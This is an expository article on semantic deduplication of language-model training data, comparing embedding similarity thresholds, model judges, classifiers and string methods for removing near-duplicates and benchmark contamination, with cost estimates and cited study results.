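The same similarity score can mean different things in different embedding models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, compared four embedding models while building a dataset of 2 trillion tokens from English web pages. They had GPT-4o label pairs with similarities from 0.90 to 1.00. With one model, over 40% of the pairs in the high-similarity ranges were false positives, which they attribute to a bias towards texts with similar openings. They chose the model whose scores best tracked the labels. With that model, deleting a document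 for a single match of 0.99 or above was still a mistake 37.5% of the time.

A score of 0.99 in this study was thus about as reliable as a score of 0.8 in the other. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues accepted any training problem that would teach a model to solve the test problem, while Li and colleagues were looking for redundant web pages. A threshold copied from a paper depends on that paper's embedding model and definition of a duplicate, so it would be safer for developers to label a few hundred pairs from their own dataset.

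Similarity scores also depend on the subject of the text. For *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public fine-tuning datasets for benchmark questions and found that texts about computer security tend to have similar embeddings by default. One benchmark question is about what could go wrong if a developer uses "==" to compare two strings in a security check. The search matched it, with a similarity above 0.75, to a question about how "==" differs from "===" in JavaScript.

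They then had a language model check a subset of the matches. The gap between what the embeddings flagged and what the judge confirmed was often enormous:

| Training data | Benchmark | Questions with a similar training text | Questions with a confirmed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K (school maths) | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval (Python) | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 (security) | 28.0% | 0.6% |
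| OpenOrca | GSM8K (school maths) | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Open-Platypus | MATH (competition maths) | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The last row is a useful check because Open-Platypus is known to contain problems from MATH. In that row, the embeddings and the judge give nearly the same result. In the other rows, relying on embeddings alone would greatly overestimate the contamination.

The confirmed figures may be somewhat low because the judge didn't check every match. It would probably also reject two school maths problems with different stories but the same solution, since it was checking for paraphrases and near-duplicates.

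### How developers choose a threshold

Recent papers use widely varying similarity thresholds, often with little justification. *GSM-SEM* (2026) uses 0.85 to remove redundant entries from a dataset and calls this value "widely recognized", but some of the papers it cites in support date from 2003 and 2011, long before current embedding models existed.

Roy Dipta and colleagues used two similarity thresholds because they wanted varied training data without disturbing the distribution of the held-out test claims. Within the training data, they deleted a factual claim if its similarity to one they had already kept was at least 0.70. When comparing training claims with held-out claims, they required 0.90. For the lower threshold, they cite earlier work on language-model data, including that of Lee and colleagues, who compared strings rather than embeddings.

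If two training claims have a similarity of 0.80, the program deletes one of them, but it keeps a training claim that has the same similarity to a test claim. Missing a paraphrase of a test claim seems worse than losing one training claim among thousands, which would be a reason to use the lower threshold when comparing training claims with test claims.

Weerawardhena and colleagues initially used a similarity range of 0.75 to 0.95 instead of a single cutoff, then raised the lower limit to 0.80 because too many security texts matched by default. They left anything above 0.95 to their string checks, which look for exact matches and shared runs of eight tokens. This avoids duplicated work, but a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.96 and no shared run of eight tokens would pass both checks.

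Li and colleagues replaced the single cutoff with a weighted vote. A match of 0.99 or above adds 8 points to a document's score, and a match between 0.98 and 0.99 adds 7. The program deletes the document only when its score passes 10, so one close match is not enough but two are. The change reduced the rate of wrong deletions in the top range from 37.5% to 28.0%.

Voting works well for the web pages that Li and colleagues were trying to thin out, some of which had hundreds of thousands of near-copies. It would be a poor way to remove a private letter, because if the web contains a single paraphrase of the letter, that paraphrase has only one close match and stays in the data.

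### Adding a model judge

A language model judge can reject pairs that an embedding model scores as similar but that aren't duplicates. To test their judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and ran it ten times on each. It classified at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs as duplicates, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate.

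The judge did worse on pairs where the training problem was more general than the test problem, missing 30.4% of them for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. These estimates are rough, since each comes from only 20 or so pairs. But the weakness is plausible, because recognizing such a pair requires working out that a solution to the training problem contains a solution to the test problem.

Judging also takes a lot of compute. The researchers searched about 350 million texts, so the most similar 0.1% amounts to 350,000 texts for each test problem. For MBPP's 257 problems, that makes 90 million pairs, each needing a call to the model, which is about 700 times as many pairs as they used for calibration.

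A smaller classifier can make this cheaper. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, on about 13,000 labelled pairs each. On held-out pairs, both had about 97% precision, with recall of 84% for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP. But the labels came from the larger judge, so these figures measure agreement with it, and the classifiers probably miss many of the same general problems.

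The precision also depends heavily on which pairs the classifier sees. A quarter of the pairs in the MBPP test were duplicates, and the classifier wrongly accepted 3 of the 420 that were not, or 0.7%. In the full dataset, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that only 4 in 10,000 texts duplicate a given MBPP exercise. With the same error rates, the precision would be

$$\frac{0.0004 \times 0.893}{0.0004 \times 0.893 + 0.9996 \times 0.0071} \approx 5\%.$$

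Among the most similar 0.1% of texts, where about 40% are duplicates, the same calculation gives 99%. The first figure is probably too pessimistic, because most random texts are much easier to reject than the non-duplicates in the test. Still, an embedding search makes the judge more accurate and saves compute. However, the judge never sees duplicates that the search misses.

### The methods compared

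Embedding search is one of several ways to catch more variants than a standard string filter does. Developers can also shorten the n-grams or compute edit distances:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Compute | Harmless text lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of 5 tokens | Edited copies that keep one short run | Translations and thorough paraphrases | Low | High. Liu and colleagues lost 31% of their data |
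| Edit distance | Copies with scattered changes | Translations, paraphrases and reordered text | High. Shilov and colleagues needed four days on 80 processors to search 5% of a dataset | Low for long passages, but includes texts that differ in one important fact |
| Embedding threshold | Paraphrases, and translations if the model is multilingual | Short passages in long documents, and equivalent problems that look different | Moderate to high, depending on the embedding model | High. Up to 40% of matches above 0.8 in one test |
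| Embedding search and judge | The duplicates that the search retrieves | Everything below the search cutoff, and some more general problems | Highest if the judge is a large model | Low. The judge accepts at most about 5% of non-duplicates |

No row in the table is best in every respect. Edit distance suits a developer who wants to prevent a model from reciting a passage, because it closely tracks how much an altered copy contributes to memorization, but it doesn't catch a fact that has been translated. Computing it only for candidate pairs found with MinHash limits the computation required. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection also accepted some false positives so that it could rerun the whole process whenever it added new data.

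With embeddings, most of the compute goes into computing the vectors. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 data-centre processors. Nearly all of that text was a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Embedding all of the pretraining data with the same model and hardware would take roughly 200 days.

A rule of thumb puts this in proportion. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on it. The researchers' embedding model had 8 billion parameters, so embedding the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about

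$$\frac{2 \times 8}{6 \times 7} \approx 38\%$$

as much compute as training on the same text once. With a 300-million-parameter embedding model, like the one that Li and colleagues chose, the figure falls to 1.4%. That is close to the 0.83% that O'Brien and colleagues spent on their topic filter, and the share shrinks further for larger trained models. The small model is affordable, but its mistakes then determine which texts a judge gets to see.

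### The cost of cutting without a judge

Developers who can't afford a judge may instead delete the texts most similar to each test question. If they delete the top 0.1%, or 10 texts in every 10,000, about four of those ten are duplicates for an average MBPP exercise, and the other six are deleted unnecessarily.

Six texts in 10,000 sounds harmless, but benchmarks have many questions. If the matches for 500 questions were independent of one another, the share of the dataset deleted would be

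$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

The true loss would be much smaller, because similar questions share many neighbours. A Python tutorial on lists may be among the closest texts to dozens of MBPP exercises, but the developer can delete it only once. If all 500 questions had exactly the same neighbours, the loss would be 0.1%. The independent case is unrealistic for MBPP, since it would imply that about 18% of the dataset consists of duplicates of beginner's exercises. Neighbours probably overlap less for a benchmark that covers many subjects, such as MMLU, so the loss there could be considerably larger.

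Cutting by rank also deletes the same amount of data whether or not the data contains any paraphrases or near-duplicates. For the MuSR murder mysteries, deleting the most similar 0.1% of Olmo 3's data would remove 350,000 texts per mystery for no benefit. A similarity cutoff of 0.5 would remove none, since even the closest texts reach only about 0.4.

A judge improves the trade considerably. If it accepts 5.5% of the non-duplicates, the six texts lost in every 10,000 become about 0.3.

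### Larger datasets flag more text

A fixed threshold removes a growing share of a dataset as the dataset grows, even if the kind of text stays the same. Each document has more potential neighbours in a larger dataset, so it is more likely to have at least one close match. If two random documents exceed the threshold with probability $p$, the share of documents with a match among $N$ documents is about

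$$1 - e^{-pN}.$$

For example, if $p$ is one in 100 million, about 1% of documents have a match in a dataset of 1 million, 9.5% in a dataset of 10 million, and 63% in a dataset of 100 million.

Kazdan and colleagues measured this growth by embedding 192 million educational web pages that had already been through deduplication. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million pages and recorded how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. Simple geometry predicts how this should change. If vectors are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number of them within a distance $r$ of a given page grows as $N r^d$. The nearest one is therefore at a distance proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the gap between the cosine similarity and 1, so

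$$1 - \cos \propto N^{-2/d}.$$

The measurements followed a power law of this kind for samples of up to about a million pages. Above about 10 million pages, neighbours became similar much faster than the formula predicts. In a fully synthetic dataset of 44 million documents, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that sample size. The researchers concluded that the synthetic text covers a narrower range of content.

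A threshold that worked well on a sample of a million documents may therefore delete far too much of the full dataset, especially if much of it is synthetic. Shortening the vectors to save storage makes this worse, because it brings neighbours closer together.

Kazdan and colleagues call these close neighbours semantic collisions, but they didn't check how many had the same content. Many web pages cover the same popular subjects, so a larger sample will contain more pairs of pages about, say, photosynthesis. Some will be paraphrases, and others will be different lessons on the same topic. Similar pairs often turned out not to be duplicates in the other studies, so it would be rash to treat all of these as redundant.

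This growth affects deduplication much more than removal from a fixed list. If a developer checks a dataset against 500 test questions, doubling the dataset roughly doubles the number of matches, so the share of the data that matches stays about the same.

### Useful text lost to deduplication

Developers already discard a lot of text as duplicates. SlimPajama keeps only about half of its source dataset. Li and colleagues cut 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies alone. Unlike removing exact copies, semantic deduplication can lose content.

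Many of the pages that Li and colleagues wanted to remove came from templates, such as salary calculators for each US state or tax pages for different jurisdictions. MinHash had not detected these pages, which the researchers describe as semantically equivalent. In the most repetitive clusters, 99.96% of the documents counted as duplicates. But a page about one state's tax rates doesn't give another state's rates. Keeping a single page may be enough to teach a model how income tax works, but it loses the facts found only on the other pages.

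The number of copies can also be a clue to a page's quality. Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all their web snapshots left some of the worst text behind. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends their work to many more languages, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens with and without MinHash deduplication. Deduplication generally helped, but the gain varied greatly between languages and was close to zero in some. Even in those languages, models improved when the developers repeated some of the surviving documents according to how many duplicates they'd had. People tend to copy pages they find useful, which may explain why this helped.

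Few studies measure how the strictness of *semantic* deduplication affects a model's quality. *ManufactuBERT* compares SemDeDup on whole documents with SemDeDup on 512-token chunks and with D4, a more aggressive method that adds two stages. Both alternatives took more compute, and neither improved the model. The comparisons covered only the first 12,500 steps of training on specialized text, so they could have missed a later benefit.

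Models trained on Li and colleagues' dataset outperformed models trained on other public datasets by an average of 1.8% across a range of benchmarks. But Li and colleagues also changed how they filtered and sampled the data, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from deduplication. To find the best threshold, researchers would have to train several models on data that differed only in the deduplication threshold, and decide whether to hold the size of the dataset constant.

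*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) argues that of two datasets with the same number of documents, the one with fewer duplicates gives a better model. This is the right comparison for a developer who has more English web text than they can use and can replace each deleted page. A developer working on Armenian or medieval history may have no replacements, and would have to train on less text or repeat what is left.

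### Text that developers rephrase on purpose

Some developers now create semantic duplicates deliberately, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. This can be useful because models often learn facts better from varied wordings than from one repeated text. Spiesberger and colleagues note that synthetic data pipelines often create such duplicates at scale, and they expect the closed training sets of leading companies to contain more of them than Olmo 3's.

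Semantic deduplication can undo the benefit of adding paraphrases to training data. If a developer rewrites an article twice and then deletes texts with similar embeddings, the deduplication program may well delete both rewrites. The compute spent on rewriting would be wasted, and the model would see only one wording of the article, which teaches it less than several would.

This is compatible with Kazdan and colleagues' warning that synthetic data are not diverse enough, because rewording an article helps a model use the facts in it but adds no new ones. A dataset made up mostly of rewrites could teach a limited set of facts very well while leaving out many others, so developers need both new sources and several wordings of each.

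Rewriting also multiplies whatever the filters missed. If one article containing a removed fact gets past the filters and the pipeline writes two new versions of it, the model will train on three accounts instead of one. Developers don't need to search for those versions by similarity if they label each rewrite with its source. They can then deduplicate the sources, leave the rewrites alone, and delete every rewrite of a source that later turns out to be unwanted. The labels don't help with paraphrases that other people published or text that a model wrote from memory, so developers still need to search for those by content.
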